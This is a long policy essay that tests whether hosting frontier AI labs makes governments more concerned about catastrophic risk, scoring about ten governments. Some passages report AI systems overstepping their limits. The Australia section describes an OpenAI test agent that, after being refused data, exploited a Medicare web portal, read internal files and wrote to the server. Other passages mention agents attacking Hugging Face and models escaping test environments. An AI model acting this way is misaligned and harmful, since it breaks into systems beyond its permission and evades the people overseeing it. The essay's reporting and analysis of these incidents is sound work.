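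India's AI governance guidelines, published in November 2025, list loss of control among the risks of AI, along with malicious use, bias, lack of transparency, systemic risks and threats to national security. Their wording refers to loss of control more directly than the American Action Plan's does, although India has no frontier lab.

India's guidelines discuss loss of control in much less depth than AISI's letter to Burnham did, and they don't consider mass death or a permanent loss of human control. They give the most attention to deepfakes, discrimination and harms to vulnerable groups, so India gets half a point. The first part of the test depends heavily on judgement, since a reader who searched the documents for the phrase "loss of control" would give India the same score as Britain.

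One of the seven principles in India's AI guidelines is "Innovation over Restraint", meaning that, other things being equal, responsible innovation should come before caution. The guidelines conclude that India doesn't need a separate AI law for now because existing laws already cover many harms. The government does impose binding rules on AI where it sees an immediate problem, and it acted on deepfakes first. In February 2026 it required online platforms to label AI-generated images, audio and video and to remove unlawful material quickly.

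India's information technology minister announced an AI safety institute in January 2025. It is a network of universities and other partners with a small centre, and its early projects covered topics such as bias, privacy, deepfake detection and machine unlearning (making a model forget part of its training data). The government set aside about 0.2 billion rupees for safe and trusted AI in the national AI programme's 2024 budget of 104 billion rupees, or 0.2%. India gets no points for testing, because this work mostly concerns hazards other than catastrophic risk. A generous judge might give half a point for creating the institute.

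The AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park. Its final declaration dealt mainly with access to AI, skills, growth and social benefits, with security and trust as one theme among several. Frontier companies voluntarily committed to share information about how people use AI and to test models better in more languages. These commitments matter a great deal to India, which has 22 officially recognised languages, but they have little to do with catastrophic risk.

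Summit signatures are a poor guide to how much a government worries about catastrophic AI risk. At the 2025 Paris summit, India and Japan signed the final statement, while the United States and Britain, which host frontier labs, refused. Their reasons were nearly opposite. The British government complained that the text didn't say enough about national security, and the American vice president warned against too much regulation.

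### The scores

The table shows the provision behind each score. California has its own row because it is the clearest case of a government imposing duties on frontier developers.

| Government | Names catastrophic risk | Binding duties on the most capable models | Funds a body that tests for it | Accepts limits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | ½: weapons and cyberattacks in the Action Plan; models that hack in the accord | 0: Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing | 1: CAISI, about $10 million a year; NSA cyber benchmarks | 0: voluntary early access for up to 30 days | 1½ |
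| Britain | 1: AISI's letter and Burnham's warning on human control | 0: no frontier AI bill | 1: AISI, about eight times CAISI's budget | ½: calls for limits, sets none | 2½ |
| Japan | ½: Hiroshima code names weapons and self-replication; the 2025 law doesn't | 0: duty to cooperate, no penalties | ½: safety institute, mostly on everyday harms | 0: aims to be the easiest place to develop AI | 1 |
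| India | ½: guidelines list loss of control briefly | 0: binding rules cover deepfakes | 0: projects on bias, privacy and deepfakes | 0: "Innovation over Restraint" | ½ |
| California | 1: defines catastrophic risk, including escape from control | 1: safety plans, incident reports, fines | 0: relies on developers' own tests | 0: no power to block a release | 2 |

Britain and the United States rank first and second among the four national governments, as the proximity claim predicts. A random ranking would put these two countries in the top two places one time in six. The United States leads Japan by only half a point, and a few reasonable changes to the scoring can remove that lead.

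| Way of counting | United States | Britain | Japan | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As scored above | 1½ | 2½ | 1 | ½ |
| Leaving out the naming of risks | 1 | 1½ | ½ | 0 |
| Only documents up to February 2026 | 1½ | 2 | 1 | ½ |
| Full credit for Japan's institute, half for America's | 1 | 2½ | 1½ | ½ |
| Crediting the United States with California's law | 3 | 2½ | 1 | ½ |
| Only binding national duties | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

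The February 2026 cut-off matters because the Japanese and Indian documents are older than the strongest British ones. With it, Britain loses its half point for limits, since its ministers only began telling companies to hold back systems after the summer's incidents. The countries' order stays the same, so the different dates alone don't explain the gap.

The ranking is less stable when someone else does the scoring. The United States and Japan swap places if Japan gets full marks for its institute and the United States loses half a point for its testers' narrow focus, and both changes would be reasonable. Britain stays ahead of Japan and India in every row except the last, where all four governments score zero.

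### Do the scores follow the labs?

The American government scores one point lower than the British one, though it should score higher if the proximity claim were right. The race with China may explain part of this, since Britain has no lead to lose by asking for restraint.

The United States is ahead of Britain only if California's law is included, and the case for including it is strong. Most of the leading American labs have their headquarters in California, which was also the first state to pass a law on catastrophic risk from frontier models. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, represented San Francisco in the state senate, so his voters included people who work at the labs and people who campaign against them.

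New York is a problem for this account, because it passed a similar law without hosting any of the leading labs. Colorado has no frontier lab either, and it passed a broad AI law in 2024, before California did, though Colorado's law dealt with discrimination. States may therefore regulate AI because their legislators are active on technology in general. The same problem arises when comparing countries, since South Korea has no frontier lab but has a national law with safety duties for very large models.

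Hosting a lab seems to matter most for testing. AISI can examine models before release because it has technical staff and the companies' cooperation. Burnham could also ask Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind directly what his researchers were seeing. But Burnham spoke the same day to Amodei, who runs an American company, and planned to call Sam Altman. Japan's agreement with Anthropic suggests that a country without a lab can gain access too.

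Japan also modelled its plans on Britain's. It opened its institute three months after the Bletchley summit, and its staffing target is the same size as the British one. If Japan's score rises over the next few years, some of that rise will come from copying a host country. The gap between hosts and other countries would then narrow even if no Japanese company got closer to the frontier.

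## Did concern grow in China and South Korea as they neared the frontier?

If nearing the frontier makes a country more concerned, signs of concern should appear or become more common after its models improve. Following one country over time tests this better than comparing several countries on a single date.

China and South Korea have moved much closer to the frontier. China's lag behind the best American models shrank from 14 months in May 2024 to roughly four to eight months in 2026, and Stanford HAI's count of notable South Korean models rose from one in 2024 to five in 2025. The Chinese government wrote about catastrophic risk before its labs narrowed the gap, and in more detail afterwards. South Korea adopted most of its safety policy before it built its stronger models.

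### China's warnings began before DeepSeek's success

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. It came close to OpenAI's best public model on many tests, and foreign observers began to treat China as a serious rival. If that success had caused concern in China, there should be little sign of concern before 2025.

There is plenty of evidence of concern in China. In October 2023 the Chinese government published a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for AI to stay under human control. Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, reported in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) that Chinese scientists had published nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months. Some dealt with the misuse of AI in biology and chemistry, and others tested language models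 for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness". Eleven research groups wrote a substantial share of the papers, so much of this work came from a small community.

In September 2024 TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published its first AI Safety Governance Framework. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* noted that the framework included frontier risks. The committee listed the use of AI to help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the possibility that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance.

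These dates count against the simplest version of the proximity claim, though how strongly depends on which capability step matters. A Chinese model passed GPT-4 in May 2024, so a defender of the claim could argue that the framework followed that step. The papers and the 2023 initiative still came before it.

| Date | Chinese models | Signs of concern in China |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2023 | – | Global AI Governance Initiative; signature at Bletchley Park |
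| May 2024 | First model to pass GPT-4 | Nearly 15 frontier safety papers a month; first official AI talks with the United States |
| September 2024 | – | Framework 1.0 |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 | 17 companies sign safety commitments |
| January–February 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | Launch of a counterpart to foreign safety institutes |
| September 2025 | – | Framework 2.0 |
| April–May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 | Policy on AI agents names loss of control |
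| July 2026 | – | Xi Jinping mentions loss of control of AI |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai delays publishing the model's weights |
| September 2026 | – | Framework 3.0; new dialogue with the United States |

### Chinese officials became more specific after 2025

R1 seems to have made the Chinese government both more enthusiastic about AI and more concerned about its risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found in June that since R1's release China had made AI a bigger part of its plans for economic growth and had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks. In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which it describes as its counterpart to the safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries.

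CnAISDA hosted a safety session at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make weapons of mass destruction. The conference also produced a Global AI Governance Action Plan with detailed safety proposals, but Concordia AI's *Special Edition* found it unclear how anyone would carry them out.

TC260 released version 2.0 of its framework on 15 September 2025. In the preface, the committee said that progress in AI had gone "beyond expectation" and gave high-performance reasoning models as one example, according to *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) in the state newspaper China Daily. This is the clearest statement in any Chinese document that an advance in AI capabilities prompted a revision. However, OpenAI had released a reasoning model four months before R1, so the committee was not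 necessarily referring to Chinese models.

Version 2.0 also sorted AI risks into five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Version 1.0 had only introduced the idea of grading AI systems. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found growing concern in the new version about misuse of open-source models and loss of control. It also noted that the framework isn't binding but may show what future standards and regulations will contain.

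Other official documents from late 2025 showed much less concern. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that very advanced AI could escape control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI without creating new duties, and official guidelines on responding to AI emergencies barely mentioned frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

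Senior officials then took up the subject in 2026. In May the cyberspace regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision). The policy lists "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents.

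Xi Jinping spoke of "loss of control" at the World AI Conference in July. DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among China specialists run by a Stanford University project, calls this his first known mention of the risk in connection with AI specifically. In January he had used the term about future technologies in general. The specialists doubt that he meant what safety researchers mean by it, an AI system pursuing goals its developers never intended. Xi distinguished risks inherent in AI from secondary ones, so he might have been thinking of faults in a model's design, but this isn't clear from the speech.

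TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) in September. The framework's preface says that AI already shows signs of improving itself, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will outrun their ability to predict and control it. Dario Amodei had given much the same reason for slowing down two days earlier, but the framework's first principle still makes innovation and development the top priority.

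The timing of the three frameworks proves little. TC260 published them in the same month of three successive years, around China's annual cybersecurity week, and AI improves so quickly that some advance in capability will always come shortly before such a document. The changes in their content are better evidence, and they suggest that concern about loss of control grew each year.

### American models worried Beijing too

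Chinese officials may have grown more concerned because of what American labs were building, which would weaken the link between their concern and China's own progress. The Standard reports that Chen Yixin, the state security minister, wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the cyberspace regulator, called for vigilance about frontier models that break out of test environments and attack real systems. OpenAI's agents had done this in July.

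The foreign ministry was also responding to Americans. When journalists asked about US researchers' warnings, a spokesperson said that governments had to strengthen safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). The ministry had accused Amodei of fearmongering, so it was willing to use the language of catastrophic risk while rejecting an American company's proposals for dealing with it.

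Chinese models caused some of the concern. In August 2026 Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to test it and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The same month, Kimi K3 got around the test environment of Britain's AI Security Institute.

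Z.ai's two-week delay is the best Chinese evidence for the proximity claim, because an advance in the company's own capabilities led directly to caution. The evidence is modest, though, because the delay was short and Anthropic had already set an example in April by keeping Mythos from the public. A company can't withdraw published weights, so the delay matters only if the extra testing changed something.

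Other labs may be moving the same way. In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, ran headlines about a new safety department at ByteDance and efforts by Moonshot AI to curb its models' use in cyberattacks. In May, Concordia AI said after testing frontier models that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its measures of risk had risen severalfold, as several models crossed a key threshold. If Chinese labs' precautions grow with their models' abilities, the labs seem to have done least about loss of control.

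### A wider meaning of safety

Chinese documents often mention AI safety, but the term has a broader meaning in China than in Britain. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) welcomes dialogue on catastrophic risks but argues that political goals remain central to the Communist Party's plans for AI, and that parts of the Party's idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Chinese officials may therefore call a chatbot unsafe because it criticises the Party.

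Framework 3.0 supports this reading. According to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a September 2026 commentary on the South Korean news site OhmyNews, the framework covers every catastrophic risk under discussion in the US Congress. TC260 also includes threats to the state's ideology, "cognitive warfare", damage to cultural diversity and obstacles to carbon neutrality. It even classes the loss of supplies through foreign export controls as a safety risk inherent in AI.

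This makes counting mentions of "safety" useless for measuring concern about catastrophe in China, but it doesn't make the passages on loss of control insincere. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told The Standard that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently. Chinese policymakers have generally treated AI as a powerful technology that standards and state oversight can contain.

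### South Korea adopted its safety policy before it had stronger models

South Korea and Britain hosted the second AI safety summit in Seoul in May 2024. At the summit, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep those risks below limits they had set. Two of the companies, Naver and Samsung, were South Korean, and one, now called Z.ai, was Chinese. None of the three was at the frontier then. Naver published its plan the following month and included loss of control among the risks.

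The government opened an AI Safety Institute that November, inside a state electronics research institute. In late December of that year, the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. The act mostly regulates how people use AI. OhmyNews says it is built around ten "high-impact" fields, including energy, healthcare, nuclear power, hiring, lending, transport and education.

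The act also covers models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, which the government later fixed at 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in California. Developers of these models must identify, assess and reduce risks over a model's whole life, set up a system for responding to safety incidents, and report to the science ministry. No South Korean company is known to have trained a model that large, so these duties apply only to foreign labs, if any. Fines can't exceed 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose them for at least the first year.

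The main push for stronger models came after all this. In August 2025 the government chose five teams, including LG AI Research, Naver and SK Telecom, to build national foundation models (general-purpose models that others can adapt). It offered them chips and data and set a target of 95% of the leading foreign models' performance. It planned to drop teams over several rounds, and had dropped Naver by early 2026.

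South Korea had been close to the frontier once before, in 2021, when Naver trained a language model with 204 billion parameters, more than OpenAI's GPT-3. Parameter count is a crude measure of quality, but few companies were working at that scale. The South Korean government showed no particular concern about catastrophe then. Hardly any other government did either, which suggests that the date mattered more than how close South Korea was to the frontier.

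South Korean policy on catastrophic risk has changed little since the national programme began. OhmyNews reports that the ministry aims to finish revising its guidelines on high-impact uses in January 2027, and that it has received only about ten requests to rule on whether a system is high-impact. The AI Safety Institute has been working with Singapore on principles for managing the risks of agents, but South Korea has no national rules on agents' identities, permissions or retirement, all of which China's new framework covers.

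The commentary recommends that South Korea start regulating AI by what it does rather than where people use it. This is one writer's view, and a ministry official might well list activity it omits. Still, if nearing the frontier were raising the government's concern, we would expect new policy on powerful models in 2026. The latest work instead concerns hiring, lending and similar uses.

### How both governments score

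The table applies the four-part document test to both countries, with the same marks as for the other four governments.

| Question | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Names catastrophic risk | 1: Framework 3.0 covers loss of control; Xi has mentioned it | ½: named in the Seoul summit's texts, but the Basic Act doesn't define it |
| Binding duties on the most capable models | ½: agent policy requires safeguards against improper behaviour | 1: Basic Act duties above 10²⁶ operations, with small fines |
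| Funds a body that tests for it | 1: state-backed laboratories test for cyber, biological and loss-of-control hazards | ½: small safety institute with a broad remit |
| Accepts limits | 0: Z.ai's delay was its own decision | 0: aims to be one of the top three AI powers |
| Total | 2½ | 2 |

China's marks are harder to defend. Since 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment before offering chatbots to the public, which is a stricter limit on release than any American or British rule. But the assessment mainly checks for forbidden content, so it earns no marks, like India's rules on deepfakes. The mark for testing rests largely on Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that published tests of models for hacking, biological misuse, deception and self-copying in 2025. The institute also builds models, so a stricter judge would give half a point because it isn't independent.

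South Korea's full point for binding duties is also generous, because its law may not yet apply to any domestic model. But none of the other five national governments has such a law.

Britain and China score 2½ points each, South Korea 2, the United States 1½, Japan 1 and India ½. The three hosts total 6½, and only 2 of the 20 possible groups of three countries, including the hosts themselves, score that high. If China's testing mark drops to half a point, 3 of the 20 match or beat the hosts' total. This is fairly good evidence that hosts do more, but not that concern rises as countries near the frontier, because the United States has the best models and ranks fourth.

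Both countries also earned most of their points too early to be responding to better models. By the end of 2024, South Korea had everything it gets points for except the exact computing threshold. China had earned its point for naming the risk by September 2024, but its half point for duties dates from May 2026, after more than a year of strong Chinese models. China's documents on agents are therefore the main part of the scores that fits the proximity claim, which predicts that concern follows better models.

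### The public did not follow

Between autumn 2023 and autumn 2024, the share of people in Ipsos polling who expected a rogue AI to cause havoc in the coming year fell from 48% to 32% in China and from 38% to 35% in South Korea. China's fall was the largest of any country polled, followed by Singapore's at seven points.

Chinese respondents became calmer about almost everything over that year, so their lower concern about rogue AI may not count against the proximity claim, even though Chinese models improved a great deal. The share expecting an asteroid to hit the Earth fell by 19 points, the share expecting a new pandemic by 12, and the share who thought it had been a bad year for their country by 14. Subtracting the asteroid share from the rogue AI share is a rough correction for this. The difference rose slightly in China, from 12 points in 2023 to 15 in 2024, and fell slightly in South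 Korea, from 21 to 19. Changes this small could easily be noise.

People in China and South Korea don't seem to have felt that advanced AI was getting nearer. The share who expected robots to look, think and speak like humans in the following year fell by 10 percentage points in China and 13 in South Korea. The poll ended in November 2024, before DeepSeek's breakthrough, so it can't show how the Chinese public reacted to having labs near the frontier. Ipsos next asked a comparable question in 2025, about escaped AI defence systems, but didn't include China in that poll.

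In that poll, the share of South Koreans who saw an escaped AI defence system as a real threat rose from 54% in 2024 to 60% in 2025. Bricker's figures for the nine other threats rose by less than one point on average, so the increase looks specific to AI rather than part of a general rise in anxiety. The timing also fits South Korea's move towards the frontier, because the first poll came in the autumn before its five notable models of 2025 and the second in the autumn after it launched the national programme.

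Two things weaken this evidence. First, Ipsos interviewed about 500 South Koreans in 2025. If the 2024 sample was the same size, the difference between the two years has a margin of error of about seven points, so the rise could be chance. Second, only Britain (seven points) and Hungary (six) had rises at least as large as South Korea's. Hungary has no important lab, and most of the British rise disappears after accounting for the other threats, because Britons became more worried about nearly all of them.

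### Were the governments following summits?

Both governments may instead have been responding to international meetings rather than to their own labs. This explanation fits South Korea very well. The government co-hosted a summit on AI safety, South Korean companies signed commitments there, and an institute modeled on Britain's opened six months later. The National Assembly was already working on AI bills before the summit, but the computing threshold is clearly borrowed from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which used 10²⁶ operations when no South Korean company was near that scale.

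Summits explain less in China's case. China attended the Seoul meeting but did not join the ministers' statement on severe risks, and four months later TC260 published a framework that covered many of the same dangers. The launch of CnAISDA could be explained by either summit diplomacy or China's progress toward the frontier, since it came weeks after R1 and in the same week as the Paris summit. Because CnAISDA represents China abroad, its creation may reflect diplomacy more than worry.

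The 2025 Paris and 2026 New Delhi summits gave far less attention to catastrophic risk than the first two had. This shift helps separate the explanations, because a government that was only following the summits should have lost interest too. South Korean policy on powerful models did slow down after 2024, but Chinese officials showed more interest, and they made their most specific statements about loss of control in 2026.

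Another kind of diplomacy could still explain the Chinese statements, since a government preparing to negotiate over dangerous AI has reason to show that it takes the danger seriously. Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and Fudan University (2026) credits the visit with bringing AI into a more practical dialogue between the two governments. The policy on agents came out the same month. TC260 released Framework 3.0 less than two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington. After that visit, the Americans announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue.

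Better Chinese models may have made that dialogue possible, because the United States has little reason to negotiate safety measures with a country whose models can't threaten it. The idea wasn't new, though. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, when Chinese models were furthest behind.

South Korea could provide a clearer test in the next few years. It already has the law, the institute and the summit promises, so only its models still have to improve. If a team in the national programme gets close to the frontier and the ministry then enforces the duties on large models or starts testing for loss of control, the most likely reason would be the country's own lab. If the ministry instead keeps concentrating on hiring and lending, the proximity claim will have failed there.

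## Which countries break the pattern?

Singapore, Canada and Australia have no frontier lab, yet each runs an AI safety institute, and scientists working in Singapore and Canada have helped set the international agenda on catastrophic risk. France has a well-known lab, Mistral AI, but gave catastrophic risk little space when it hosted a global AI summit in February 2025. A defender of the proximity claim could reply that these countries are closer to the frontier, or further from it, than they look. That reply is convincing only if closeness could have been defined that way before anyone knew how worried each country was.

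All four governments signed the Bletchley declaration, so signing it adds no marks on the four-part document test. The marks for Singapore, Canada and France are based on documents up to February 2026, before the year's incidents. Australia's marks include documents up to the start of December, because most of the relevant events there happened after June.

### Singapore convenes but doesn't regulate

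Singapore's main language models don't compete with the leading ones. They come from AI Singapore, a national programme that serves Southeast Asian languages and has lately adapted models from Google and Alibaba. Even so, in April 2025 the government brought together more than 100 researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and academics from the United States and China. They agreed on the Singapore Consensus, a list of AI safety research priorities that covers how to assess dangerous abilities and the risk of losing control of AI, how to build systems that behave as intended, and how to monitor and correct them after release.

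The text is the work of the scientists, while the government's frameworks for generative AI (2024) and AI agents (2026) are voluntary and mostly cover matters such as data, testing, incident reporting and accountability for mistakes. Singapore therefore gets half a point for naming the risk, as does Japan, which led the writing of the Hiroshima code. It gets another half point for its safety institute, which it created in May 2024 by giving the title to an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University. It gets nothing for binding duties or limits, so its total is 1, the same as Japan's.

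Singapore is therefore an exception in diplomacy, but not in law or spending. It would still count against the proximity claim if closeness meant contact with the people who build frontier models. A leading machine learning conference brought many of them to Singapore the same week in April 2025, but the conference moves every year, and hosting it for a week is unlikely to make a government more worried about extinction. Google DeepMind also has a research lab in Singapore, but the company announced it about seven months after the Consensus.

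A simpler explanation is that Singapore has long offered neutral ground to rivals. It hosted the meeting of the Chinese and Taiwanese leaders in 2015 and the Trump–Kim summit in 2018. Someone who knew this record but nothing about Singapore's labs could have predicted that it would host talks between American and Chinese AI researchers.

### Canada has the pioneers but not the lab

Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal did much of the work that made modern AI possible, and both now warn that it could end in catastrophe. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that governments commissioned after the Bletchley Park summit. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is trying to design safer AI.

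Canada also has Cohere, a Toronto company that trains its own language models and sells them to businesses. Cohere signed the safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, but its models are not near the frontier, so Canada counts as a host only under the loose standard that also includes France and South Korea. Even under that standard, Cohere would be weak evidence that hosting labs makes a country worry more about catastrophic risk, since its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, argued in 2023 that talk of doomsday distracts from the harm AI already does.

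The Canadian government has done less about AI risk than its scientists' fame would suggest. It opened an AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, largely for research. Its AI bill, which would have imposed duties on "high-impact" systems, lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. A few months later, the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said Canada would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation. When Canada chaired the G7 that June, the leaders' statement on AI was about prosperity, adoption and energy. Canada gets half a point for naming the risk and half a point for its institute, for a total of 1.

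Defining closeness by where the field's founders live predicts concern poorly, though it might save the claim for researchers and could have been proposed long before 2023. Richard Sutton, another founder of the field, works in Alberta and has argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity rather than try to prevent it. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and comes from France, has for years dismissed fears of an AI takeover. The definition also fails for governments, because Canada's government scores no higher than Japan's.

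Hinton's concern may come more from what he saw at an American company than from living in Toronto, which would still fit part of the proximity claim. He worked for Google from 2013 and left in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, after large language models had changed his mind. Bengio reached similar conclusions at about the same time without working for a frontier lab, so working inside one can't have been necessary.

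### An OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

Australia is the most informative case because a foreign lab's system affected it directly. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into a statistics website for Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

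OpenAI had told the agent to research medical spending and had not given it the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent tried to get non-public data from a government health research agency and failed. It then found that, without an account or password, it could make the Medicare site's server run instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

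OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of past test and training runs that it began after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, nearly twelve weeks after the breach, by emailing an inbox meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Government staff first read the email about a day and a half later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated its impact as low, and took the site offline. The offices of the prime minister and other ministers learned of the incident on 19 September. Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it the same day, after a ministerial staffer asked whether anyone had told the institute.

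The institute was only months old, but its absence from the case shows that having a safety institute is weak evidence of a government's habits. The officials involved treated the incident as a website fault. They cared more about whether patient data was safe than about an AI system getting round a refusal on its own initiative, the kind of behavior that worries people who study loss of control.

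Prime minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. He said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, while his deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor. The harm was small, but Medicare is a trusted institution and the story dominated the headlines, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports. Australians were already wary of AI. In a JWS Research poll from August, cited in the same article, 44% saw it as a risk and 17% as an opportunity.

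On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney and agreed that the government might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't reported it (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended. Both OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome a law requiring them to report such breaches, and admitted that they currently decide for themselves whether to tell anyone (LBC's *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*).

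### Did the breach change Australian policy?

Australia had considered rules for powerful models before. In 2024 the government proposed ten mandatory guardrails in a consultation paper that acknowledged possible catastrophic harm, including through weapons, and discussed loss of control, according to *Mandatory Guardrails*, a policy group's summary. That November a Senate committee recommended an AI law that would treat general-purpose models as high-risk (Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024)). A year later the government shelved the guardrails, as business had wanted (Johnson (2025), *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*). The government promised to rely on existing laws and to spend A$30 million on a safety institute.

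| Date | Step | Duties on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Consultation paper on ten guardrails | Proposed, as part of rules for AI in general |
| December 2025 | National AI Plan | Shelved |
| 15 July 2026 | Promise of legislated AI standards | None stated |
| 24 September 2026 | Albanese discloses the breach; taskforce set up | Under review |
| 10 November 2026 | Promise of a regulator and penalties | Six proposed |

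The July announcement is the best baseline because the government made it after the breach but before knowing about it. In *AI in Australia's interests*, the Prime Minister of Australia promised a law in early 2027 that would make large data centres pay for their own power and would protect artists' work. The announcement listed safety only as one of several requirements for companies, along with energy and water.

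By 10 November the same planned law also covered frontier developers. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists six proposed duties. Companies would have to keep models secure throughout development and deployment, identify and manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish their safety frameworks, and adapt as standards change. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties". The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered because of the breach. One was to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

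This sequence is good evidence that the breach changed what the law will cover, but weaker evidence that Australia wouldn't have acted otherwise, because the law was already on its way and news of the Hugging Face attack had reached Australia in July. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said that the breach had confirmed the government's existing priorities, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. Ministers have an obvious reason to say so, since otherwise they would have to admit that they shelved the guardrails six months too early. Albanese also had voters in mind, and took the American midterm elections as a sign that AI companies lose community support if they don't earn it.

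None of this is law yet. The November announcement has no start date and no threshold for which companies it covers. A parliamentary committee's final report was more detailed, asking for outside evaluators with "employee-like access" to labs, much as Dario Amodei had proposed. Labs that train their models abroad could meet this duty through the international network of safety institutes, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). That would give Australia some say over training abroad, but only if host countries' institutes cooperate.

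Australia gets a full point for naming the risk, although a stricter judge would take off half because the government shelved the paper that named it. It gets only half a point for testing because the work is new. Its institute has begun to test frontier systems and works on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) with the national science agency, according to GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced* (2026). Australia's total is 1½, the same as the American federal government's. It would have scored the same in August, before it knew of the breach, because the test gives no credit for announcements. If the law passes as described, Australia will have 2½, the same as Britain and China.

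### Does being hacked make a country close?

Counting Australia as close to the frontier because a frontier system broke into its website would make the claim nearly empty. OpenAI's agents can reach any website on the internet, and the 100 or more organisations OpenAI notified were spread around the world. By that standard, Japan and India are as close as Australia.

A narrower version, that governments act after an AI system harms them or their citizens, would be a useful hypothesis. Someone could have stated it in advance, and it can be tested on other cases. If it is right, Canada should also be moving towards mandatory reporting, since LBC has reported that rogue agents tried to hack a Canadian government website too. But this hypothesis is about experience of harm, not about who develops the technology.

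The American response helps to separate the two. Hugging Face is an American company, and OpenAI's agents probed American government sites as well. The American government responded with a voluntary accord, while the Australian government promised penalties. Like other countries without labs, Australia gives up less by setting strict rules, but it still has something to lose. OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to buy computing power from large data centres planned in Australia, and the government wants them to train models there because it believes this would give it more "access and influence".

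A country might count as close to the labs if it hosts their data centres, assuming influence comes with training sites. Someone could have proposed this definition in advance too. India would then count as close, because Google is building one of its largest AI sites there, but India has the lowest score of any government tested.

### France and the Paris summit

France hosted the third AI summit in February 2025, with India as co-chair. The French government renamed the event from a safety summit to an "action" summit and gave it five themes, including work, innovation and AI in the public interest. Safety was covered under the theme "trust in AI".

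The final texts of the first three summits show this change. The Bletchley declaration referred to catastrophic harm, and at Seoul in 2024 ministers described severe risks in detail, including help with chemical and biological weapons and models that evade human oversight or copy themselves without permission. The Paris statement does not use the word "catastrophic" or mention loss of control. Its signatories praised the two earlier summits, noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there, and promised to keep working on transparency and the integrity of information. Most of the text is about access, jobs, energy use and market concentration.

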